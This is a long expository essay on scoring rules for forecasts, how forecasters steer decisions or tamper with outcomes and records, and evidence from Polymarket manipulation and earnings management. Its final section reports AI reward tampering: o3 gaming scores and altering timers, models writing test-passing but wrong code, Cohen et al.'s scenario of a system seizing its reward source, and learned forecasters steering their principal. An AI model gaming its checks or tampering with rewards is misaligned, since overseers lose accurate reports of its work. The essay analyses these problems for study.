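In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, the principal avoids the need to randomise by asking a single expert which action to take. She must then give the expert a reason to recommend the action she would prefer. The simplest way is to pay the expert according to her utility, which measures how good the outcome is for her. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving the expert shares in the principal's project.

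A fixed number of shares would lead the expert to recommend surgery, but the principal wouldn't learn how likely recovery is. To find out, she can sell shares at a range of prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the patient recovers, and she offers one at 1 cent, one at 2 cents and so on up to $1. An expert who thinks recovery has a 50% chance will buy every share that costs less than 50 cents, which reveals the forecast. The expected profit is $12.25 with surgery and $3 with medication, so the expert also profits more by recommending the right action.

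If the prices rise in very small steps, this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to charging the Brier loss and paying a bonus of 1 for each recovery. In the earlier example of an event with a fixed point of 30%, the same bonus led the forecaster to report 52.5%, well above the truth. It does not cause that error here, because the forecast can change only which action the principal takes, and the bonus makes the forecaster favor the action with the higher chance of recovery.

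The principal learns less when there are more than two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments which reliably produce the best recommendation give the expert no strict reason to report anything about the outcome except its expected utility. A forecast that most patients will partly recover may have the same expected utility as a forecast that most will either recover fully or die. The expert must then expect the same payment for either report. Any extra reward for getting these details right would tempt the expert to recommend actions with predictable results.

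Boeken and colleagues offer a solution for a principal who knows that her options differ in expected utility by more than some minimum. She can reward the forecaster for the utility she obtains and add an accuracy score too small to outweigh that minimum. In the surgery example, the difference is 0.25. If the reward is 1 for a recovery plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), an honest forecaster expects 0.65, and one who steers her towards medication expects about 0.41. The accuracy score cannot exceed 0.2, so it can't make up for the 0.25 that the forecaster loses by steering.

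To set a safe accuracy payment, the decision maker needs to know how far apart the options are in value, but not which is better. Someone who has to ask which is better will often be unsure of the gap too. If two options might be almost equally good, no accuracy payment is small enough to be safe.

The larger difficulty is that she has to put a number on every outcome, such as recovery with a lasting disability. She could instead ask for the full conditional forecasts, make her own choice and afterwards report a number for how good the result was, but Hudson points out that the outcome may change her preferences or her ability to report them. If the number is only a stand-in for what she wants, the forecaster has a reason to raise the number rather than help her, as in the usual cases of Goodhart's law. With several experts, according to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the principal must also not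 let any of them bet against her project, since they could then profit from giving bad advice.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution doesn't require the principal to value outcomes numerically or to take actions she dislikes. She asks two forecasters for a full set of conditional forecasts, takes an action, and scores both on their forecasts for that action:

Score = rival's loss − own loss

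With more than two forecasters, she uses the average loss of the others in place of the rival's loss. The scores always add up to zero, so whatever one forecaster gains, the others lose.

To see what this does to steering, let q be the true probability under the action she takes, p the forecaster's own report and r the rival's. With the Brier loss,

Expected score = [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

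= (r − q)² − (p − q)²

The forecaster preferred medication to surgery only because a more predictable action lowers the expected loss of a correct forecast. When the forecaster is scored against a rival, that action lowers the rival's expected loss by the same amount, so the irreducible uncertainty cancels. If both forecasters are honest, each expects a score of zero whatever the principal does.

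She still has to decide what to do when they disagree. In the main version of the scheme, she judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone has given for it. Suppose both forecasters honestly say 25% for medication:

| A's forecast for surgery | B's forecast for surgery | Principal's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Surgery | 0 | 0 |
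| 20% | 50% | Surgery | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | Medication | 0 | 0 |

If only A lies, the patient still has surgery and A loses points. If both lie, the patient gets medication, but B can then gain 0.09 by switching to 50%, which sends the patient to surgery. Exaggeration is unstable too. If both say 60% for medication, the principal prescribes it. Either forecaster can then gain about 0.12 by going back to 25%, because the other's 60% still leads the principal to prescribe medication.

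A set of reports is an equilibrium if no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that action.

Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, since nobody gains or loses by them, but the size of the error is limited. Suppose medication had a 40% chance of success and A said 20%. B could then say 51%, which would lead the principal to prescribe medication. B's forecast would be 11 points too high and A's 20 points too low, so B would win. Under the Brier loss, a forecast for an action not taken can be off by no more than the gap between that action and the best one, which is 10 points here. With the original 25% for medication, the gap is 25 points, so a forecaster could say that recovery on medication is impossible. The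 log score prevents that, because a rival could expose the forecaster to an infinite loss.

If the principal wants reliable forecasts for several actions, she can randomise among them. Chen and colleagues required every action, however terrible, to have some chance of being chosen. With competing forecasters, she can leave out any action she would refuse to take if she knew the truth, and Hudson shows that the forecasters still do best by being honest about the remaining ones.

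Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this form of scoring works whatever the principal's preferences are. The only possible variation is to add an amount that depends solely on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson infers that honest advice is unlikely to arise by accident and that someone has to build in the competition deliberately. The theorem doesn't exclude paying for utility, since such payments treat good and bad outcomes differently. It also doesn't establish how badly other symmetric rules would do in ordinary cases.

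A diner who wants forecasts for every dish at every restaurant may face thousands of options. According to Hudson, she can divide them into two halves, ask about each half, keep the better one and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. She can also ask one forecaster which option she will choose, and then have the competing forecasters compare that option with all the rest.

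Honest forecasts can still mislead her if they lump important outcomes together. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a principal who is deciding whether to replace some software:

| Outcome | Value to the principal | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
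| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 against 7.45. But if the forecaster reports a single figure for "failure", and the principal assumes that half of all failures are minor, she will value the old software at 7.1 and the new software at about 7.8. She then replaces the old software, although every number she heard was true. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to choose the right set of outcomes. With two forecasters, the principal can reward the second for splitting an outcome in a way that changes her decision, and penalise the first for omitting the distinction.

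### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested the competition on small neural networks. Each simulated decision had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the circumstances. A separate network with random settings determined the true probabilities. The principal, also simulated, had random preferences and was more likely to take an action if the forecast for it looked good to her. The training signal included the effect of each forecast on her choice, so the learner could learn to steer her. Hudson lists several ways a learner might acquire this tendency without being designed for it, but in this experiment it was built into the training.

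Some learners trained on ordinary log loss. Others competed against a frozen copy of themselves that made identical forecasts. A third group competed against themselves using two slightly different forecasts, which they made by switching off random parts of the network.

The learners without competition had the best accuracy on the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about the same point. With either form of competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility both kept rising and ended higher. A principal who could check only the forecasts for actions she had taken would have picked a learner without competition, which was steering her choice of action.

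Hudson attributes the fall in overall accuracy to a self-reinforcing process. When an action's forecast is inaccurate, the learner can improve its score by steering the principal away from that action. Training also discourages any correction to the forecast that would make her more likely to take the action.

A second experiment began with learners that already steered the principal. Competition against an identical copy had almost the same effect as removing the signal about her choices from training. The formula predicts this, because identical forecasts have equal losses under every action. Changing the action therefore gains nothing, and only the ordinary incentive to be accurate remains. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) guessed that this was because the principal tried a wider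 range of actions. The published version suggests instead that small differences give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action taken.

The main results held when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasters or had the principal average their forecasts. These results show that competition can remove a strong incentive to steer, at least in a small artificial world where the rival is a version of the same network.

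### Forecasters who know different things

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues give an example that suggests what can happen when some don't. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but has reason to think A's chance is 70%. The manager pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, which cancels irreducible uncertainty just as Hudson's formula does.

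If the manager hires B, the expert has not improved the prediction and so earns nothing. If she hires A, the expert expects to earn 0.01 under the Brier loss, the square of the 10-point correction. The expert therefore wants her to hire A, the worse developer, and can get her to do so by pretending that B is incompetent.

With two simultaneous forecasts, understating B's chances doesn't work if the manager trusts the most favourable forecast for each developer, because the rival's 80% for B still stands. The expert can exaggerate A's chances instead, but has to say more than 80% to get A hired. If A's true chance is 70%, that report is over 10 points too high while the rival's 60% is only 10 points too low, so the expert gains nothing by exaggerating. But if the expert knows that A's chance is 75%, a report of 81% is only 6 points too high, while the rival's is 15 points too low. The expert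 then expects to gain about 0.02 by exaggerating, and the manager hires A, who has a 75% chance of finishing on time, instead of B, who has an 80% chance.

In general, this exaggeration benefits the expert if A's true chance is more than halfway from the rival's forecast for A to the forecast for B. Competition has removed the preference for predictable actions, but a forecaster who knows more than the rival about one action has a new reason to want that action taken. This calculation assumes the rival's report stays fixed. A rival who suspected the expert knew more might report a different forecast, and the result would then depend on what each believed about the other.

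Hudson leaves this case to future work, but considers it less worrying when both forecasters are part of the same model. Hudson also notes that the learners with slightly different forecasts did not become dishonest. But those differences came from switching off random parts of one network, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage on any particular action. This makes it a weak test of what a real specialist would do. Hudson and colleagues still describe the result as applying to forecasters with the same beliefs.

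### Collusion

Hudson and colleagues chose zero-sum scores for their own scheme partly to prevent collusion, since two forecasters whose scores add up to zero can't both gain by working together. But the two can still lie together without lowering either score. In the surgery example, each scores zero whether both say 50% or both say 20%. If each owned a few shares in the company that makes the medication, they would prefer to both say 20%. Each could still gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, so it would last only if they trusted each other or could punish whoever broke it.

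An independent third forecaster would make this harder. If that forecaster honestly says 50% for surgery, the principal operates. The honest forecaster expects to gain 0.09, and the other two expect to lose 0.045 each. More generally, a group can't expect a net gain against an outsider who reports the true probabilities. Its members would need an outside interest large enough to outweigh their losses, and even then they couldn't make an action look worse than it is if the outsider had described it accurately.

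Cooperation among forecasters can also help the principal. Suppose she averages ten forecasts, all of which give 0% for surgery and 25% for medication. No forecaster can change her choice alone, because one forecast can raise the average for surgery to at most 10% and lower the average for medication to at most 22.5%. This is an equilibrium in which she takes the worse action. If nine of the forecasters agree to tell the truth, the average for surgery rises to 45%, she chooses surgery, and the nine gain while the tenth loses. Hudson proves that when groups can coordinate like this, averaging works with any number of forecasters.

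The hardest case may be two copies of the same program. If they always give the same forecast, both score zero whatever it is, so the competition gives them no incentive to be honest. Hudson's training avoids this by holding the rival's forecast fixed while adjusting the learner, so the learner improves its score whenever it moves closer to the truth. But a program that chose its forecasts by reasoning about their effects might infer that its copy would reach the same conclusion. Hudson and colleagues argue that one system without memory can play both roles and have no incentive to collude. A lack of memory does stop the copies from trading favours over time, but copies that reason identically can still give the same false forecast.

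## Acting on the event or on its measurement

The forecasters discussed so far changed outcomes only by influencing what other people did. Many forecasters can also change outcomes themselves. For example, an employee might work on a project, predict whether it will finish on time, and keep the log of when it finished. After forecasting a delay, the employee can cause one or simply enter a later date in the log.

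Causing a delay and entering a false date in the log earn the same score, because the principal computes the Brier loss from the forecast and the recorded outcome. But the delay harms the project itself, while the false date misleads everyone who relies on the log.

### When tampering pays

A forecaster who cares only about the score gains from tampering when

Gain in score × chance that the attempt changes the result > cost

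Changing the outcome involves effort, money and the risk of punishment, all measured in the same units as the score. If a forecaster reported a probability p of "yes", turning a "yes" into a "no" lowers their Brier loss by 1 − 2p, which is their stake in the outcome.

Take the event with a 30% chance again, and suppose that the forecast itself has no effect on it. The forecaster can try to prevent the event and would succeed half the time, so an attempt lowers the chance from 30% to 15%. The value of the attempt depends on the earlier forecast:

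| Earlier forecast | Gain if "yes" becomes "no" | Value of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.150 |

Suppose an attempt to influence the event lowers its chance from 30% to 15% and adds 0.07 to the forecaster's loss. A forecaster who has honestly said 30% won't make the attempt, but one who plans it from the start will say 15% and then have good reason to go through with it. The expected Brier loss is then 0.1275, or 0.1975 with the added 0.07, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecaster who leaves the event alone. Because the event now has a 15% chance, the forecast is correct, and checking the forecasts against the outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

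Someone who alters the record can also wait to see the outcome and act only if it goes against their forecast. If that also works half the time, an attempt is worth 0.20 to a forecaster who said 30% and 0.35 to one who said 15%. A penalty that stops people from interfering with the event may therefore be much too small to stop them from altering the record.

### Paying people not to cause harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, looked for ways to pay forecasters without ever rewarding them for harming the principal. In one example, a market on terrorist attacks, someone could profit by betting on an attack and then helping to cause it. The paper describes all the proper scoring rules that avoid this problem.

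The bonus that led an expert to recommend surgery shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the employee has given the project a 30% chance of finishing on time. Under the Brier loss alone, a late finish is better for the employee by 0.4. If the principal adds a bonus of 1 for finishing on time, an on-time finish becomes better by 0.6. For any report p, the advantage of finishing on time is now 2p, which is never negative, so the employee never gains by causing a delay. A smaller bonus wouldn't work for every report. With a bonus of 0.5, an employee who had reported less than 25% would still prefer a late finish.

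The bonus protects the project but increases the incentive to falsify the log. If an employee said 90%, recording a late project as on time would gain them 0.8 without the bonus and 1.8 with it.

Protection also becomes expensive when many people take part. Suppose the principal pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, and someone lowers the forecast chance of finishing a project on time from 80% to 50%. That person gains 0.39 if the project is late and loses 0.21 if it is on time, which gives them a reason to delay it. The total payment for improvements stays limited however many people contribute, because it depends only on the difference between the first forecast and the last. But to remove the incentive to delay, the principal must also pay a separate bonus to everyone who could sabotage the project. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the ratio of the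 cost of a scheme that never rewards harm to the cost of one without this protection grows in proportion to the number of participants.

### When the principal wants the forecast to come true

An electricity company can keep less capacity in reserve if its customers say when they will use power and then do as they said. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies such forecasts, which people make about their own actions. In one example, a worker has to photograph a place tomorrow, either by day or at night. She prefers the day if it is sunny (70% likely) and the night if it rains (10% likely). If it is cloudy (20% likely), she has no preference and plans to toss a coin, so her chance of going by day is 80%.

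Suppose she forecasts an 80% chance of going by day, and her employer pays her by a strictly proper rule worth up to 5 points. She will earn 4.85 points for going by day and 1.21 for going at night. Because of this difference, she will go by day if it is cloudy, which raises her chance of going by day to 90% and makes her forecast wrong. A forecast of 90% would have been right, because she would still go by day if it were cloudy, but the payment wouldn't be large enough to keep her from waiting until night if it rained.

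Oka and colleagues prove that if the worker knows the chances of each kind of weather, the forecast that is best for her overall always matches what she will do. Only strictly proper rules guarantee this. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that every strictly proper rule rewards false forecasts for some events, because the forecaster in that finding could change the probability only by misreporting it. The worker can change it by acting, and whatever she plans to do, she earns most by forecasting it honestly.

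She can lose something by being predictable. If the largest payment were 9 points instead of 5, she would do best to promise to go by day and keep the promise even in the rain. The employer would get a perfect forecast but perhaps worse photographs. According to Oka and colleagues, this loss can't exceed the largest payment. They tested how well a program could find good forecasts and plans in such situations, but not whether people behave like the worker.

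### Employees who bet and managers who forecast

Some companies, including Google and Hewlett-Packard, have let employees bet on company matters in internal prediction markets. A contract might pay $1 if a project meets its deadline, so its price serves as a forecast. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on a project and can also make some sacrifice to help or hinder it. They help the project if they have bet on its success and hinder it if they have bet on its failure.

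These efforts usually don't cancel out. In the model, employees push harder the further the market price is from their own estimate. Suppose two employees are equally cautious and, allowing for everyone's efforts, one gives the project a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%. The market price will be about 21%. The optimist is 19 points above it and the pessimist 11 points below, so the optimist pushes harder, and the project becomes more likely to succeed than it would have been without a market. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist pushes harder.

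In this two-person market, the net push is therefore towards 50%, whereas a single forecaster under the Brier loss has an incentive to make the event either certain or impossible. The employees waste much of their effort working against each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone can influence the project and that nobody bets to move the price. They had no data from real markets and left the size of the effect to later research.

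Managers of public companies are in a similar position when they forecast annual profits, because they help produce the profits and oversee the accounts that measure them. Kasznik proposed in 1999 that managers who have issued a forecast will adjust reported earnings towards it, raising earnings that would fall short and lowering earnings that would exceed it. He expected more adjustment when a forecasting error would harm the managers more, through lawsuits or a loss of reputation for accuracy. This harm is probably greater when the forecast was too optimistic. His hypothesis is the payoff test applied to accounting, since managers gain by avoiding the harm.

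Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* cites Kasznik's work as evidence that companies manage their earnings. It also reports some evidence that companies change their operations to meet analysts' annual forecasts. However, companies that publish short-term earnings forecasts tend to have smaller unexplained accounting adjustments than companies that publish none. Making a forecast may therefore tempt managers to adjust the accounts, even though managers who forecast may not adjust them more than other managers overall.

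Managers can act on the event, for example by cutting research spending, or on the record, by choosing accounting methods that bring income forward. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. The executives said they would rather manage earnings through economic actions that might do long-term damage than through accounting choices, even permitted ones. Of those surveyed, 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings.

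These answers suggest that rules against false records may lead some people to change the event instead, possibly at greater cost to the company. But the executives chose what to disclose, and they may find it easier to admit to postponing a project than to stretching the accounts.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Much more detailed evidence comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events with digital currency. On February 12, 2026, it launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new period begins every five minutes, day and night. Someone betting on the outcome can improve their chances of winning by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds.

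Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this in trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They divided each five-minute period into ten-second intervals and compared the months before Polymarket launched such contracts with the eight weeks after. Net buying or selling in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was 50% higher after the launch.

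The increase in trading was largest when pushing the price could most easily change the result. In about 6% of periods, market prices still implied a chance of between 40% and 60% for each side ten seconds before the end. The increase in these periods was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. If the traders had been reacting to news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they moved it.

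In the typical period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The smaller market could still affect the larger one, because a bettor needs to influence the Bitcoin price only in the last few seconds, and a small movement is often enough. In half of all periods, the price ended within 0.07% of where it began.

Dai and colleagues then singled out the tenth of periods with the largest final burst of trading. In these 1,613 periods, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times the usual amount for an interval of the same period. They call these periods manipulated. In about half of them, the burst went against the side that the market favoured. Here is how often the less favoured side then won:

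| Favoured side's chance ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins after a push in its direction | Underdog wins in other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

The last row shows how much more tampering can earn when the forecast is extreme. A contract on the underdog costs ten cents or less. If it pays $1 a third of the time, it returns more than three times its price on average, before the cost of moving Bitcoin's price. A contract priced at 50 cents can at best double the bettor's money.

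The table alone doesn't prove manipulation, because heavy buying tends to raise a price whatever the buyer's motive. Periods with a large late burst would contain more upsets than usual even if nobody held a bet. The timing and the reversals are better evidence, because they fit a temporary push on the price and are hard to explain as a response to news.

Another possible explanation is hedging. A trader who has sold many contracts on a price rise might buy Bitcoin to limit the loss if the price does rise. Dai and colleagues reply that a contract's value hardly responds to small price movements once one side is almost certain to win, so traders have little to hedge in the periods where the upsets are most surprising. They add that a trader's exposure builds up throughout the five minutes, while the burst of Bitcoin trading comes at the end.

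### Who lost money

Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of every account. They labelled 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as manipulators. Each had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Market makers, in the table below, are traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell:

| Group | Average profit per manipulated period | Average profit per other period |
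|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled manipulators | $5,096 | $6 |
| Market makers | −$381 | $215 |
| Everyone else | −$4,715 | −$221 |

Over the eight weeks, the labelled accounts gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

These sums may overstate manipulators' profits, because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts based on how much they had made. Accounts that had been lucky in those periods would also show large gains there and almost none elsewhere, and everyone else would show the matching losses. A stricter test would be to choose the accounts in one month and check whether they still profited from late bursts in the next, under the same settlement rule. The price data don't depend on this choice of accounts, so they are stronger evidence that manipulation took place than the account data are of how much it earned.

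### Longer periods and average prices

Dai and colleagues examine two ways to make a push less profitable. One is to lengthen the betting period, which gives the price more time to move well away from its starting point, so fewer periods end close enough for a push to matter. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same kind of settlement price and was the most popular of these contracts before the five-minute one arrived. At its close, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no sign of a reversal.

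The other is to settle on an average price instead of the price at a single moment. Polymarket made this change on August 14, 2026, a few weeks after the press reported on an early version of the research. It began using the average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect on the result.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the first 79 days of the 60-second rule. Before, late trading jumped 3.3 times as much in the undecided periods as in the others. Afterwards, there was no detectable difference. Underdogs with less than a 10% chance had won 27% of the time after a push in their direction, and now won 2.5% of the time, close to the 2% in other periods. (For the later figures, Dai and colleagues took the market's forecast 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging begins.)

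This is the best evidence that much of the late trading was manipulation. A change in how Polymarket settles bets would give a trader with real news about Bitcoin no reason to stop acting on it in undecided periods. The profits of the 921 accounts that met the definition of a manipulator before the change also fell, from $7.4 million in manipulated periods to $8,000, though part of the drop could be because their earlier profits were partly luck. Bettors could in principle push the price throughout the whole minute, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that they did.

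The bettors acted on the event rather than its measurement, since Bitcoin's price actually moved and Polymarket recorded it correctly. But the contract let them make a lot of money from the price over a few seconds, while most people who bet on Bitcoin going up presumably had a more lasting rise in mind.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket also takes bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, it settled them using an automatic weather station that the French weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's temperature readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, each time producing the highest reading of the day.

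On April 15, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis in which the firm Bubblemaps found no such jump at any other station in the area.

People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, and the amount for each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month. One anonymous trader bet $119 that the temperature would go above 18°C on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. The price implied a chance of about 0.6%. NPR reports that the stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet and that the trader later deleted the account.

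Météo-France's technicians examined the data and the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among the first to report the readings, told Insurance Journal that there had been "a data manipulation". The police were still investigating when NPR published its report. The suggestion that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter came from online forums, not from investigators.

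The sudden jump and the normal readings nearby make interference with the sensor plausible. The winning bet gives someone a motive, but it doesn't show that the trader went near the sensor or knew anyone who did. Neither report describes an official finding on whether anyone interfered with the sensor or whether the trader was involved.

Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on April 19. In July, France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket entirely, as Lellouche (2026) reports in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*. The order was part of a campaign against illegal betting and doesn't settle what happened to the thermometer.

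If someone did heat the sensor, the tampering would have been very profitable. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, a bet like the one on April 15 would be worth about $2,000 on average. The tampering would also harm people who had never heard of the bet, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali's firm uses them to certify insurance policies that pay out automatically in certain weather.

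The record that decides a bet can also be a news report. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

### Reward tampering

Some AI systems learn by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, that measures how well they did. Training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The reward may come from a sensor, software or a person pressing a button, and a system that can interfere with that source can raise its reward without doing the task.

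In 2021 Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analysed this problem with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Take a program that earns reward by writing code that passes a set of tests. The intended route is

action → quality of the code → test results → reward

If the program can edit the tests, another arrow runs directly from its action to the test results. If it can edit the software that turns results into rewards, another arrow runs from its action to the reward, bypassing the results. A system that plans its actions to maximise reward has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to the reward.

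Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the information that goes into the reward from tampering with the formula that calculates it. Heating the Paris thermometer would be the first kind, and persuading Polymarket to use a different thermometer would resemble the second. Preventing one kind doesn't prevent the other. The diagrams show where an incentive exists, but not how large the gain is, how likely an attempt is to work or what the learner would give up by trying, so a designer also needs something like the payoff test.

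Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that even perfectly accurate rewards could lead an advanced system to tamper. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI system as its reward. From its past rewards, the system could conclude that it is rewarded for whatever makes the number on the box high, or for whatever makes the camera read a high number. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two explanations fit every observation equally well.

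A system that wants more reward therefore has a reason to find out which is right. It could test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the system has learned that it doesn't need to improve the world to get more reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system would then try to protect its source of reward from people who might remove the card, with disastrous results for them.

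More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the box and the camera would always agree. But the argument assumes that the system forms theories about where its reward comes from, plans experiments to test them, and has no strong initial preference for the theory its designers intended. It also assumes that the system can interfere with the camera and would lose little by running the experiment. Cohen and colleagues think these assumptions are plausible for very advanced systems. Whether real training methods produce systems that reason about reward in this way is a separate question.

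### From bettors to trained learners

A bettor doesn't need to experiment with the camera to learn that the bet is about a reading, because Polymarket's rules state which thermometer counts. Company managers also know which numbers investors will compare with their forecasts. Both can judge whether tampering is worthwhile before they try it, even if they have never been rewarded for it.

These cases show that a score can make interference worthwhile by creating a large enough gain, and the Bitcoin data show that changing how the result is measured can remove most of that gain. This evidence can't show that a trained learner would discover the same opportunities, since its training may give it no signal about the effects of tampering.

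Tests of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, provide more direct evidence. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at research engineering tasks. In some cases it interfered with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. On a much larger set of software tasks, METR found that o3 gamed the scoring in only 8 of 1,087 attempts.

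METR thought the difference arose mainly because the model could see how the scoring worked in the research engineering tasks. That would fit the payoff test, since a visible scoring method makes an attempt to game it more likely to succeed. METR also described the behaviour to o3 and asked ten times whether it matched what the user wanted, and o3 said no every time. This makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to a simple misunderstanding of the task, although o3's answers don't reveal why it acted as it did earlier.

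The rate can vary a good deal between models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported how often its models wrote code that passed the tests they were given without solving the general problem. On average, Claude Opus 4 did this 67% less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 69% less often. This kind of gaming is milder than changing a timer, because it exploits gaps in the tests without changing them.

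All these models worked on a computer that also held some of the tests or timers used to judge them. A learner that only states probabilities may have no such access. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained models to forecast events whose outcomes were already recorded, and the models could not change the events or the records.

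## How training determines whether a learner uses its influence

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters by trial and error, making any forecast that scored above average more likely. That method could teach a model to steer events if people read each forecast before the event and reacted to it. The risk therefore depends both on whether a forecast can affect the outcome used to score it and on whether the training method rewards that effect.

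### What the training signal contains

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss on an example would change if each of the network's internal settings changed slightly, then adjusts every setting in the direction that lowers the loss. The outcome is a constant in this calculation. If the report is p and the outcome is y, the Brier loss is (p − y)² and its slope is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − q) over many events with true probability q. In the example with a fixed point of 30% and an influence of 0.3, the average slope is zero for a learner that reports 30%, so it keeps reporting 30%.

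The expected loss of a published forecast changes at the rate 2(p − q) + α(1 − 2p). At 30% the second term is 0.12, so a slightly lower forecast would score better. Gradient descent leaves out the second term because no formula in the training program links the forecast to the outcome.

A learner can lower its loss by trial and error, without a formula. If it publishes 30% for some events and 29% for others, the 29% forecasts will eventually show a lower average loss, whatever the reason. A method that favours the better-scoring forecast will move down past 29% until it reaches 15%. But the difference in loss between 30% and 29% is so small relative to the noise that it would take about 200,000 forecasts of each kind to reach twice its standard error.

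| How the learner trains | Where it settles in the 30% example |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on recorded outcomes | 30% |
| Trial and error on recorded outcomes | 30% |
| Gradient descent on events that follow its published forecasts | 30% |
| Trial and error on events that follow its published forecasts | 15% |

In the first two rows, the forecast can't affect the outcome. In the third row, the learner gets no credit for any effect its forecast has on the outcome, and the result is the same fixed point that repeated retraining reached. The last method is the only one that rewards the learner for influencing the outcome.

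In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls guessing an answer that already exists "postdiction". A language model that learns to guess the next word of an old document is postdicting, because somebody wrote that word before training began. Byrnes argues that most of what people call predictive learning, in machines and in brains, is postdiction. In truly predictive learning, a passenger whose train arrived late would recall exactly what they knew at departure and correct the forecast they made then. Hindsight bias shows that people rarely manage this.

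Byrnes also prefers gradient descent to trial and error because it protects against some kinds of tampering. Suppose a program happens to use memory in a pattern that flips bits where the correct answers are stored, and this improves its score. Trial and error would reinforce the pattern. Gradient descent follows only the intended steps of the calculation, so it is as likely to remove the pattern as to keep it. This protection depends on calculating the gradient from the formula. If a programmer instead estimated it by changing each setting slightly and rerunning the program to see how the score changed, the estimate would include the effect of the flipped bits.

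Researchers have several names for learning that improves a score through one channel and ignores another. In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski lists "myopia", "stop-gradients" and his own term, "directionality". He compares this kind of learning to standard game theory, in which players consider the effects of their actions but not the effects of other players knowing their strategy.

### Tests for a hidden incentive

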